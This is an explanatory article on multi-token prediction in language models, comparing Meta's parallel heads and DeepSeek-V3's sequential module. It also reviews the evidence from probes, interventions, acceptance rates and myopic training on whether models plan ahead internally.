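# Multi-token prediction and internal planning in language models

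## What would it mean for a language model to plan ahead?

A language model is a computer program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Most language models learn by next-token prediction (NTP), which means predicting the next token at every position in a very large body of text. Multi-token prediction (MTP) trains a model to predict several of the following tokens at every position. Meta published one MTP design in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used another in its DeepSeek-V3 model that December. Developers of the method have suggested that the extra predictions lead a model to plan ahead. To test this, we need some idea of what planning could be in a system that outputs one token at a time, and what would count as a sign of it.

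### One sentence, one token at a time

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave language models sentences such as *Someone who handles financial records is an accountant* with the last two words missing. The choice between *a* and *an* depends on the next word, which the model has not yet written. For simplicity, we treat each word as one token.

Given the words up to *is*, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how a program generates text by picking a token based on these probabilities, adding it to the text, and running the model again on the longer text. The program therefore picks the article before the noun, so any preparation for *accountant* at that point has to be in the numbers the model computes before the article is picked.

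Those numbers come from a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. One run of the network over a text is called a forward pass. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, which a stack of layers transforms. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from different positions. At *is*, the network computes a weight for every position so far and adds a weighted sum of information from those positions to the hidden state. A mask sets the weight of every later position to zero. The hidden state at *is* can therefore include information from *financial records* but not from *accountant*, so the network must have inferred anything it contains about accountants.

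In the last step, according to *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026), a single matrix called the output head converts the final hidden state into one score per vocabulary item. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Training compares these probabilities with the real text. The cross-entropy loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. If *an* received a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; if it received 0.05, the loss is about 3.0. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, write the NTP loss for a text of $T$ tokens as the average

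$$L_{\text{NTP}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability that the model gives it after the tokens before it. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's weights, over and over, so as to lower this average.

In teacher forcing, the tokens to the right of the bar always come from the real text, even when the model would have written something else. Suppose the model favours *a* after *is*. Training penalises that once, then supplies the correct *an* as input and scores the prediction of *accountant*. The model therefore never has to continue from its own mistaken *a*. Hanna and Ameisen suggest, following earlier work by Bachmann and Nagarajan, that this may weaken the pressure to plan.

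### The hypothesis

With MTP, the loss at *is* includes the error in predicting *accountant* as well as *an*. In Meta's design, both predictions start from the same hidden state, while DeepSeek's supplies the true *an* before predicting *accountant*. In both designs, the hidden state at *is* may hold more information about the noun, because that information now directly lowers the loss.

*SEED* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, states that predicting several tokens from one hidden state forces that state to encode information about later tokens, and that this encourages the model to plan implicitly. The first claim seems plausible, but the second needs separate evidence, since a network can carry information that it does not use. *SEED* supports its account with probes, small models that predict the tokens one to five places ahead from the hidden states. These probes are evidence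 only about what the hidden states contain.

Next-token prediction (NTP) doesn't rule out planning either. Later positions attend to earlier hidden states, so training on the loss at *accountant* also adjusts the computation at the earlier token *is*. The hypothesis is about how much the extra targets in multi-token prediction add.

### What counts as internal planning

A language model plans internally when it represents something about later tokens and uses it to choose earlier ones, within the forward pass and without written reasoning. This differs from planning in the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, which anyone can read. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) also expect a good planner to consider several plausible continuations before it commits to one.

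Claims about planning often fail to distinguish between findings of different strength. Suppose a model writes *is an accountant*. The weakest finding is that the later token is *decodable*, meaning that *accountant* can be predicted from the hidden state at *is*. A stronger finding is that this state affects the later token, so that changing it makes the model write a different noun. Hanna and Ameisen call this forward planning. In what they call backward planning, which is stronger still, the representation of *accountant* makes the model write *an*, which fits the noun that follows. Only backward planning matches the ordinary sense of planning, in which a goal governs the steps towards it.

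Their contrasting example is *The capital of Texas is Austin*. A model may well represent *Austin* as early as the word *Texas*, and removing that representation may stop it from writing *Austin* later. But the representation doesn't affect the word in between, because *is* would follow *Texas* whichever city came next.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn a similar idea into a test. They look for an internal component that points towards a future token, subtract it from the hidden state, and let the model continue writing. They count the result as planning if the future token disappears and both the next token and at least one other token on the way to it change. This test is easier to automate than Hanna and Ameisen's condition, but it is also easier to pass, because a disturbance that only disrupts the model will change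 the words in between too. Nainani and colleagues exclude cases where the text becomes nonsense. Hanna and Ameisen also ask whether the words in between suit the later word.

### Probes

A probe is a small, separate model trained to recover one piece of information from hidden states. For the running example, a researcher would collect the hidden states at *is* from thousands of similar sentences, pair each with the noun that followed, train a classifier on the pairs, and test it on new sentences. High accuracy shows that the noun can be decoded from the hidden states, but the language model may not use that information.

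One reason is that the probe itself can learn the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probes to predict those labels. A probe with one hidden layer of its own scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, so most of its success could come from memorising words. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, so its accuracy on the real task is much better evidence about ELMo. Accuracy is hard to interpret without such a control. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a negative result from a linear probe shows only that a property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes.

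Future tokens can also be predictable simply because text is regular. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could recover many future tokens from its hidden states, although continuing the series takes no planning. Comparing the probe with a predictor that has no access to the hidden states controls for this. Ma and Rui (2026) made this comparison on ordinary text in three models in *Where's the Plan?*, using plain word frequencies as the baseline. At eight tokens ahead, the probes predicted no better than the baseline.

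Word frequencies are a weak baseline, and a stronger one can change the conclusion. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models write 2,000 stories and used probes on the hidden states to predict the types of upcoming events, such as a change in the relations between characters. The probes beat the base rates of these types for at least four events ahead. They also did significantly better than predictors that used only the text written so far, but only for the next event. Much of the apparent foresight may therefore have been a reasonable guess that any reader could make from the story so far.

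The same doubt applies to the running example. Attention may copy *financial records* into the hidden state at *is*, and the probe, trained on many such sentences, may be what infers *accountant* from it, rather than the model. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoid trained probes and instead estimate the mutual information between compressed summaries of hidden states, which measures how much knowing one summary reduces uncertainty about another. This removes the probe's learning from the measurement, but it does not show that the model uses the information, and they do not treat the estimate as a direct measure of planning.

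### Interventions

To test whether a model uses information in a hidden state, researchers change the state and observe whether the output changes as predicted. They may delete or amplify part of the state, add a chosen direction to it, or replace it with the state from another prompt (activation patching).

Changing a model's hidden states can produce results that contradict a probe. Hanna and Ameisen prompted models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. A probe identified the coming animal from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3 8B (1 is perfect). They then replaced the states at that position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The other animal appeared in at most 10% of cases in every model tested, and the original animal usually stayed. The states at that position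 therefore had little effect on which animal appeared, although a plan spread over several positions could have survived the swap.

They split the computation of Qwen-3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, into features that each tend to respond to one concept. On the article task, they found features for *accountant* active at *is*. Setting such features to zero lowered the probability of a correct *an*. Multiplying them by five raised it in sentences that the model had got wrong, whereas amplifying random features did not help. The effect became much weaker when they froze all other features, so most of it runs through further steps in the network. If the features for *accountant* only added to the score of *an* directly, no planning would be involved. The result is therefore evidence of backward planning over a distance of one word.

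Interventions can also mislead, because a modified hidden state may be one that the network never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. If the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$, combining the horizontal coordinate of one point on the rim with the vertical coordinate of another can produce a point $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, well outside the disc. Some such departures are harmless, but others activate pathways that are inactive in normal use, and the output may then confirm a hypothesis for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes one way this can happen. Two parts of a hidden state normally cancel each other, and changing only one of them creates an effect that the intact model does not have.

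An effect may also depend on the rest of the network staying the same. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that changing one site at a time generally cannot establish whether its effect would persist after a change elsewhere. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In one well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small, they found that altering an upstream component shifted the effect of the downstream component by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size.

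The position where an intervention has the most influence is also weak evidence of where the model settles on a word. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found that when small open models completed rhymes, injected features had the most influence right before the rhyming word, but random features tended to peak there too. An intervention at that point has the shortest path to the output.

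### Why better scores are not enough

Most reports on MTP begin with benchmark scores, which don't show whether a model plans ahead. For example, Hanna and Ameisen's article task contains 458 nouns, 353 of which take *a*. A model can get 77% of them right by always writing *a*, as the smallest Qwen-3 models did, without representing any noun in advance.

Another of their tasks tests the later word and the earlier one separately. The models had to complete sentences such as *There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1*. Models of every size supplied the correct number when they were given the correct verb. But when they had to choose the verb themselves, those below 8 billion parameters mostly failed to write *is* and produced phrases like *there are 1 dog*, an error that a test of the number alone would have missed.

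Success on a harder task doesn't establish that a model planned either. Nainani and colleagues examined a rhyme that Google's Gemma-2-2B had completed correctly and found no component that met their criteria for planning. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cautions that a model trained with MTP can improve in its behaviour and still rely on shortcuts that bypass the rules of the task. The extra targets might also make a model better at grammar, recall or arithmetic, any of which would raise its scores. Attributing the gain to planning would require comparing models that differ only in the training objective and showing that the one trained on later tokens makes more use of them when it chooses earlier ones.

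## How do parallel heads and sequential modules work?

Multi-token prediction began as a way to generate text faster. A transformer can process every position of an existing text in one forward pass, but it needs a separate pass to generate each new token. Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit (2018), in *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models*, proposed guessing a block of tokens in one pass and checking the whole block in the next.

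### From faster generation to a training objective

The method repeats three steps: predict, verify and accept. First, several output heads on one network each predict one of the next few tokens. The network then processes these predictions as text and computes which token its ordinary next-token head would pick at each position. Finally, the program keeps the predictions that come before the first disagreement. In one example, the heads predict *in*, *the* and *bus*. The ordinary head also picks *in* and *the*, but then picks *car*, so the program keeps two tokens and predicts again from there. If the model always picks its most probable token, the final text is the same as if it had generated one token at a time.

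Checking adds little overhead, because the pass that verifies one block also computes every head's output at every position in it. The guesses for the next block are therefore ready as soon as the program finds where the accepted part ends. With $k$ heads and perfect guesses, a text of $m$ tokens takes about $m/k$ passes instead of $m$.

Stern and colleagues added such heads to a finished English–German translation model and trained it further. The losses of all the heads together did not fit into memory, so for each batch they picked one head at random and trained on its loss alone. When they froze the original network and trained only the new layer, the highest average was 1.76 accepted tokens per round. When they trained the whole network, the highest average rose to 3.01, but translation quality fell from 26.00 to 24.27 on BLEU, a score that measures overlap with human translations.

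*ProphetNet* (Qi, Yan and colleagues, 2020) used the extra predictions to train better models. It trained a network that reads one text, such as an article, and writes another, such as a summary of it. At every position of the output, the network predicts the next $n$ tokens, and the loss adds up the errors with weights that can be smaller for more distant tokens. The paper used two tokens with equal weights. Each prediction has its own stream of hidden states, which begins with a placeholder and attends to the hidden states of the main network. The streams share the main network's parameters, so removing the streams after training leaves an ordinary transformer.

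*ProphetNet* is also an early source of the planning hypothesis. Qi and colleagues write that the objective "explicitly encourages the model to plan for future tokens" and prevents it from relying too much on strong local patterns, such as common word pairs. Their experiments tested only the quality of summaries and generated questions.

### Meta's parallel heads

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, brought the two lines of work together. They used a network with several heads, much like the translation model, but trained it to predict several tokens from the start, on up to a trillion tokens of code. If $x_t$ is the last token the network has processed, their loss for $n$ predictions per position is

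$$L_n = -\sum_{t}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i(x_{t+i}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability from head $i$. With $n=1$ this is the next-token loss, except that it is a sum and not an average. With $n=4$, each position adds four terms, all with the same weight.

The predictions share most of the computation. A trunk $s$, made of many transformer layers, processes the text and produces a hidden state at each position. Each head $h_i$ is one more transformer layer, which takes the trunk's hidden states as input. All heads share a single output matrix $U$:

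$$p_i(\,\cdot\mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,h_i(s(x_1,\dots,x_t))\big).$$

No head receives information from another head in this formula. The derivation replaces the probability of the whole block of $n$ tokens with a product of $n$ separate probabilities. This makes the computation manageable, but it treats the tokens as independent of each other given the trunk's output for the text so far, which is rarely true of real text.

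Extra heads add weights, and a larger model would probably do better whatever its training objective. Gloeckle and colleagues therefore remove one trunk layer for each head beyond the first. If the next-token model has 32 layers, including its single head, the four-token model has 28 trunk layers and four one-layer heads. Both models have 32 layers in total, but the four-token model's next-token prediction passes through only 29, so in this respect the comparison slightly favours ordinary training.

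They also tried heads that build on each other. In the "causal" version, the head for the second token works on the output of the head for the next token, and so on outwards. In the "anticausal" version, the network first computes its prediction for the most distant token, and each nearer prediction builds on that result. This order resembles planning backwards from a goal. Both versions improved on next-token training, but less consistently than the independent heads. In both, a head receives the hidden state from which another head predicts a token, not the actual token.

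### Fitting several heads into memory

The translation experiments used randomly chosen heads because memory was limited. Each head produces a score for every item in the vocabulary at every position. The vocabulary size $V$ is much larger than the length $d$ of a hidden state, so these scores take up most of the memory. Training also needs their gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each score changed. A simple program computes the scores of all $n$ heads before it computes any gradients, so its peak memory grows as $O(nV+d)$.

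Meta's program handles the heads one at a time:

1. It runs the trunk once and keeps the resulting hidden states.
2. It computes the scores and the loss of the first head, then works backwards from that loss to the trunk's output. This gives a gradient of length $d$ at each position.
3. It stores this gradient and deletes the scores.
4. It does the same for each remaining head and adds the new gradient to the stored one.
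5. It runs the backward pass through the trunk once, using the sum.

The resulting gradient is the same as before, because the gradient of a sum of losses is the sum of their gradients. Only one head's scores exist at any time, so peak memory falls to $O(V+d)$ and every head can contribute to every training step. For example, with a vocabulary of 32,000 and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, four heads would need about 132,000 numbers per position in the simple version and 36,000 in Meta's.

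Gloeckle and colleagues write in their summary that multi-token prediction has "no overhead in training time", but they measured some. Training with four heads took 22% longer than ordinary training for the smallest model, with 0.3 billion parameters, and 7–9% longer for those with 3 billion or more. They attribute this to how their program spreads the work across processors and expect a better implementation to remove it.

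### DeepSeek's sequential module

DeepSeek (2024) credits Meta's paper as the inspiration for the objective in DeepSeek-V3, but changed how the extra prediction works. The trunk of DeepSeek-V3 is a complete language model with 61 layers and its own output head. A small module on top of the trunk predicts one additional token. The design allows a chain of $D$ modules, each predicting one token further than the last, and DeepSeek-V3 uses $D=1$.

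Let $h_i^0$ be the trunk's hidden state at position $i$, and $e(x)$ the embedding of token $x$, which is the vector that represents the token at the network's input. Module $k$ begins by combining two vectors:

$$g_i^k = M_k\big[\mathrm{norm}(h_i^{k-1})\,;\,\mathrm{norm}(e(x_{i+k}))\big].$$

DeepSeek-V3 has only one such module, so $k=1$ and the two vectors are the trunk's state at position $i$ and the embedding of the true next token, $x_{i+1}$. The function $\mathrm{norm}$ divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries, which keeps the two at a similar scale. The semicolon denotes joining them end to end. Each vector has 7,168 numbers, so the joined vector has 14,336, and the matrix $M_k$ projects it back to 7,168.

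A single transformer block $B_k$ then processes the combined vectors at all positions that still have a token to predict:

$$(h_1^k,\dots,h_{T-k}^k) = B_k(g_1^k,\dots,g_{T-k}^k).$$

Here $T$ is the length of the input. Like any transformer block, this one contains attention, so its output at position $i$ can draw on the combined vectors at earlier positions too. The main model's own output head converts the result into probabilities for the token two places after $i$, or $k+1$ places in general:

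$$P_{i+k+1}^k = \mathrm{OutHead}(h_i^k).$$

The loss of module $k$ is the usual cross-entropy,

$$L^k = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=k+2}^{T+1}\log P_j^k[x_j],$$

where $P_j^k[x_j]$ is the probability that the module gave to the true token at position $j$. Training averages this loss over the modules, multiplies it by a weight $\lambda$, and adds the result to the main model's next-token loss:

$$L_{\text{MTP}} = \frac{\lambda}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}L^k.$$

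DeepSeek set $\lambda$ to 0.3 for the first 10 trillion training tokens and to 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion. The additional token's loss therefore has about 23% of the total weight at first and 9% later, compared with half in a two-token version of Meta's loss. The gradient of the additional token's loss flows through the module into the trunk, so it also changes the main model.

A second module would continue the chain by joining the first module's output at position $i$ to the embedding of the true token $x_{i+2}$ and predicting $x_{i+3}$. DeepSeek compares this chain to EAGLE, an earlier method for faster generation, but says it uses the modules mainly to improve training. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, point out that the modules add training time, which DeepSeek leaves out when it compares models with and without them.

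### One sentence through both designs

The table shows how Meta's design with two heads and DeepSeek's with one module handle the sentence *Ada is training as an accountant*, where each word is treated as one token. In both designs, the model predicts the next token at each position from the text in the second column.

| Position | Text so far | Next token | Token after that | Meta's second head predicts it from | DeepSeek's module predicts it from |
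|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | is | training | Ada | Ada is |
| 2 | Ada is | training | as | Ada is | Ada is training |
| 3 | Ada is training | as | an | Ada is training | Ada is training as |
| 4 | Ada is training as | an | accountant | Ada is training as | Ada is training as an |
| 5 | Ada is training as an | accountant | – | – | – |

Ordinary next-token training produces five loss terms from this sentence. Both multi-token designs produce nine, because the first four positions also have a target two tokens ahead.

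At position 4, Meta's trunk has processed *Ada is training as*. The first head uses the trunk's hidden states to predict the next token, and the loss compares its prediction with *an*. The second head uses the same hidden states, without *an* as input, to predict the token after that, and the loss compares its prediction with *accountant*.

DeepSeek's main model also predicts *an* at position 4. The module then combines the trunk's state at *as* with the embedding of *an* to make its own prediction, and the loss compares that prediction with *accountant*. This again uses teacher forcing, now for the extra prediction.

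Meta's design, with four heads, predicts up to four tokens ahead, while DeepSeek-V3 predicts at most two. At position 2, after *Ada is*, Meta's loss compares the four predictions with *training*, *as*, *an* and *accountant*. The full sentence produces 14 loss terms, and *accountant* is the target in four of them, at positions 2 to 5.

### What the middle word changes

Suppose in the training data *Ada is training as* continues with *a nurse* in 40% of cases, *an accountant* in 30% and *an engineer* in 30%. The best possible next-token prediction gives 0.6 to *an* and 0.4 to *a*. Meta's second head has to cover all three cases at once, so its best prediction is 0.4 for *nurse* and 0.3 for each of the others. Taking the most probable token from each head therefore produces *an nurse*, which never occurs in the data, even though each head's prediction is the best possible.

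DeepSeek's module can't make this mistake if it has learned the pattern. Given *an*, it assigns 0.5 to *accountant*, 0.5 to *engineer* and 0 to *nurse*. Its loss on *accountant* is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$, compared with $-\log 0.3 \approx 1.20$ for Meta's head. Averaged over the three continuations, the lowest possible loss is about 1.09 for Meta's second head and about 0.42 for the module. Part of the loss for Meta's head comes from predicting the noun without the article as input.

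The module at position 4 and the main model at position 5 both have the text *Ada is training as an*, and both predict *accountant*. But the main model can process *an* with 61 layers, while the module has only one block. The module therefore depends on the trunk having already computed something useful at *as*, such as a set of likely occupations that the module can narrow down using *an*. Meta's head also benefits if the trunk represents occupations at *as*, but it needs them already weighted by how likely each is overall.

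Both designs thus reward the trunk for representing the occupation early, but neither adds a term that rewards using it to choose between *a* and *an*. Only the next-token loss, which ordinary training already includes, scores that choice. The extra loss could still help indirectly if the trunk represents the occupation more clearly and later layers use it to choose the article. DeepSeek suggests that its objective "may enable the model to pre-plan its representations", which fits preparation for later predictions better than backward planning, where the later word shapes the earlier one.

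### Generating text with the extra parts

The extra heads and modules are optional after training. Meta's model can run with only its next-token head, and DeepSeek's main model works without its module. Both then generate text exactly as an ordinary language model does, so any planning they learned from multi-token training must take place in the trunk and the next-token head.

The other option is to keep the extra parts and use them to draft tokens, as Stern and colleagues did. This is a form of speculative decoding, in which a fast predictor proposes tokens and the main model checks several of them in one pass. Many systems use a separate small model as the predictor, but a multi-token model already has a predictor built in.

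When drafting text after *Ada is training as*, Meta's heads propose *an* and *nurse* at the same time. The check accepts *an* but rejects *nurse*, because the next-token head gives another word a higher probability after *an*. In DeepSeek's design, the main model first picks *an*, and the module then takes *an* as input and proposes *accountant*. During training, the module receives the true word from the text instead of the model's pick.

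Gloeckle and colleagues measured how much time this saves in models with 7 billion parameters. The table shows their results next to DeepSeek's. Tokens per pass include the one token that an ordinary model would produce.

| Model and text | Predictions per pass | Tokens gained per pass | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, code | 4 | 3.50 | 3.05× |
| Meta, Wikipedia | 4 | 3.12 | 2.74× |
| Meta, books | 4 | 3.09 | 2.67× |
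| Meta, code read byte by byte | 8 | 7.04 bytes | 6.39× |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2 | about 1.85–1.90 | 1.8× |

DeepSeek reports that the main model accepts 85–90% of the module's proposals, depending on the topic. Together with the one guaranteed token, this gives an average of 1.85–1.90 tokens per step, the range in the last row. The measured speedup is slightly lower because running the module also takes time. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports an acceptance rate of 80–90% in practical use, with the same speedup. It adds that drafting slightly reduces throughput, the total number of tokens the system produces for all users, even though each user gets an answer sooner.

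The byte-level result is less impressive than it looks because a byte is a much smaller unit than a token. Meta equates 314 billion bytes of its code with about 116 billion tokens, or 2.7 bytes per token. At that rate, seven bytes are about 2.6 tokens, which is fewer than the ordinary four-token model gained on code.

### What an acceptance rate measures

An acceptance rate of 85–90% means that the draft and the main model usually predict the same token. It doesn't show whether anything about the later token influenced the choice of the earlier one, so it doesn't establish that the model plans ahead. As with probes, a draft can be right simply because the text is regular. After *in spite*, for example, the word *of* is almost certain.

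Stern and colleagues' translation experiments show that acceptance depends strongly on how predictable the text is. They trained some models on translations written by another model instead of by people, expecting this text to be more regular. With eight heads and the whole network trained, this raised the average number of accepted tokens from 3.01 to 4.69.

The number of tokens gained per round also depends on the rule for accepting guesses. In another experiment, Stern and colleagues used the method to enlarge small images, where each token is a colour intensity between 0 and 255. One model gained 2.04 tokens per round when its guesses had to match exactly. The same model, with no change in its ability to look ahead, gained 6.79 when the program accepted any guess within two intensity levels.

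Acceptance can also be high in models that are bad at their tasks, because a draft can match the model's output even when that output is wrong. In *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction*, a paper from Tencent, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small models with DeepSeek's design, which other Chinese developers have adopted for models such as MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next. With one module, acceptance ranged from 80% to 94% across seven benchmarks, although average accuracy was only about 11%. Acceptance was highest on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

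Their longer chains also show why most developers use few modules. In a 2-billion-parameter model with four modules, each module's proposals were right 81–84% of the time on a set of exam questions when all the earlier ones had been accepted. But one rejection ends the block, so these rates multiply. The program kept the first proposal 82% of the time, the second 67%, the third 54% and the fourth 45%.

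Zhao and colleagues then extended the chain from 4 to 16 modules while keeping the main model frozen, and generation became another 35% faster. The main model still chose every token the same way as before, so none of this speedup can have come from better planning.

A drafting head works much like a probe. DeepSeek's acceptance rate is hard to interpret even as a probe result, though, because the module receives the middle token and may infer much from it. A more informative comparison would use the same kind of head on two trunks, one trained only on the next token and one trained on several. The translation experiments come close to this. Letting the whole network change raised the number of accepted tokens from 1.76 to 3.01, which suggests that its hidden states came to hold more usable information about later words, but the translations got worse.

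## How short-sighted is ordinary next-token training?

Models trained with next-token prediction (NTP) hold information about later tokens, even though this training looks short-sighted. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. At some layers, they could predict the model's later tokens from a single hidden state with more than 48% accuracy.

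Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* whether next-token prediction (NTP) trains a network to prepare for later tokens, or whether the network's information about later tokens is a by-product of predicting the next one. Any benefit of multi-token prediction (MTP) must be in addition to what NTP already provides.

### How later errors reach earlier computation

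In the running example, the model predicts *is* at *records*, *an* at *is*, and *accountant* at *an*. Suppose it gives *accountant* too low a probability. The computation at *an* used attention to read the hidden state at *is*, so the error depends partly on what the network computed at *is*. Training traces the error back through attention and adjusts that earlier computation too. This makes the state at *is* more useful for predicting *accountant*, even if it doesn't improve the prediction of *an*.

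A transformer uses the same weights at every position. To separate the effects, Wu and colleagues imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy of the weights, $\theta_i$. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the gradient for the shared weights $\theta$ is the sum

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j.$$

For the three positions, the terms form this table:

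| Computation at | Loss on *is* | Loss on *an* | Loss on *accountant* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *records* | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_1$ | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_2$ | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_3$ |
| *is* | 0 | $\nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_2$ | $\nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_3$ |
| *an* | 0 | 0 | $\nabla_{\theta_3}\ell_3$ |

The terms on the diagonal improve each position's computation for its own prediction. The three terms above the diagonal, called off-diagonal terms, improve it for later predictions. The zeros are there because the attention mask stops later positions from affecting earlier predictions. A text of 64 positions has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones, although the count doesn't measure their size.

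The loss on *accountant* can change the hidden state at *is*, but it can't penalise the model for favouring the wrong article there, because teacher forcing supplies the correct article whatever the model predicted.

### Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and the myopia gap

Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways an earlier hidden state can help a later prediction. In pre-caching, the network computes information for later positions even though it doesn't help the current prediction. Breadcrumbs are information that the network computes only because it helps the current prediction, but that later positions can also use. If the state at *is* represents *accountant*, this helps predict *an*, and the next position can then reuse it as a breadcrumb. Information at *is* that only helps predict a word two sentences later would be pre-caching.

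To tell the two apart, they trained models without the off-diagonal terms, a method they call myopic training. Their program gives attention a copy of the earlier hidden states and treats it as constant, so no gradient flows back through it. The model still learns how best to read earlier states, but training doesn't adjust those states to help later positions, so any help they provide is breadcrumbs. The myopia gap is the loss of a myopic model minus the loss of an ordinary one.

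Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, myopic training converges to a model whose computation at each position is optimal for the current prediction, taking earlier positions as fixed. One condition is that the loss is strongly convex, or roughly shaped like a single bowl. The losses of real neural networks don't have this shape, so the theorem helps motivate the method but doesn't guarantee that it will produce such a model in practice.

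A small myopia gap doesn't rule out planning. Knowing the noun helps predict the article, so the diagonal term at *is* already rewards a model for representing *accountant* there. Even a myopic model could therefore learn the one-word backward planning that Hanna and Ameisen found. An artificial task designed by Wu and colleagues shows that a large gap doesn't establish planning either.

### A task that requires preparation

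In this task, a network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$ at each position. The switch is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the network has to output

$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n.$$

When the switch is off, the network only has to copy the current number. When it is on, the network has to add up the sines of the ten previous numbers, each multiplied by ten.

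A two-layer network can do this by preparing for later positions. At every position, the first layer computes and stores $\sin(10x_n)$, even though this is useless for the output at that position. The second layer then adds up ten stored values. A network that stores nothing has to compute all ten sines in one layer, which is much harder.

The loss divided by $p$ was between 0.003 and 0.096 with ordinary training and between 0.97 and 1.26 with myopic training. A network that always outputs zero scores 1.26. Ordinary training taught the network to store values even at $p=0.01$, where a stored value has about a 90% chance of never being useful ($0.99^{10}\approx0.90$).

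Linear probes recovered $\sin(10x_n)$ from the first layer's output at position $n$. The probes could not have computed it from $x_n$ themselves, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ have almost no linear relationship.

The network was clearly pre-caching, but it wasn't planning. Its outputs never become inputs in this task, so it can't choose an earlier output to help produce a later one.

### How much GPT-2 and Pythia prepare

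Wu and colleagues then trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 4.6 million text sequences of up to 64 tokens. They compared ordinary and myopic training with a version in which the states from earlier positions were all zero, so the model could use only the current token.

| Model | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
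| Past hidden states zeroed | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, whereas removing the past adds 2.05 to the loss. The myopic model thus kept about 94% of the benefit of earlier context without being trained to prepare for later positions. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in a model of this size. The myopic model was slightly better at the start of a text, where it could devote all its computation to the next token, but it soon fell behind.

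They also measured how much preparing for later positions worsens the ordinary model's prediction of the next token. They trained another network that takes all its past hidden states from the finished ordinary model and only has to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, just 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the preparation makes next-token prediction only slightly worse.

Larger models seem to prepare more. Wu and colleagues tested models from the open Pythia family with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from 70 million upwards. However, these models had already learned from a large body of text with ordinary training, and the experiment trained them further on 10 million sequences. Part of the larger gap may therefore reflect how much a large model has to relearn when the training method changes. The sequences again had only 64 tokens, so the experiment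 could not measure preparation over longer distances.

### Planning a rhyme

Later research looked for planning in larger models, often using rhyming couplets. The second line of a couplet should rhyme with the first, and a writer who has an ending in mind can choose the rest of the line to lead up to it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the best-known example. Given the line *He saw a carrot and had to grab it*, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with *His hunger was like a starving rabbit*. The researchers found features for *rabbit* and *habit* active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The *rabbit* features also contributed to the choice of *like*, through features that respond to comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the *rabbit* features, the model wrote a line that led to *habit* instead.

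They also injected features for *rabbit* or *green* into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, one line about moonlight ended with the *verdant green* of a meadow. In the carrot poem, injecting *green* had an effect only at the line break. This is evidence of backward planning over several words, because the intervention changed the words leading up to the ending as well as the ending itself. The evidence comes from one closed model, though, and the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

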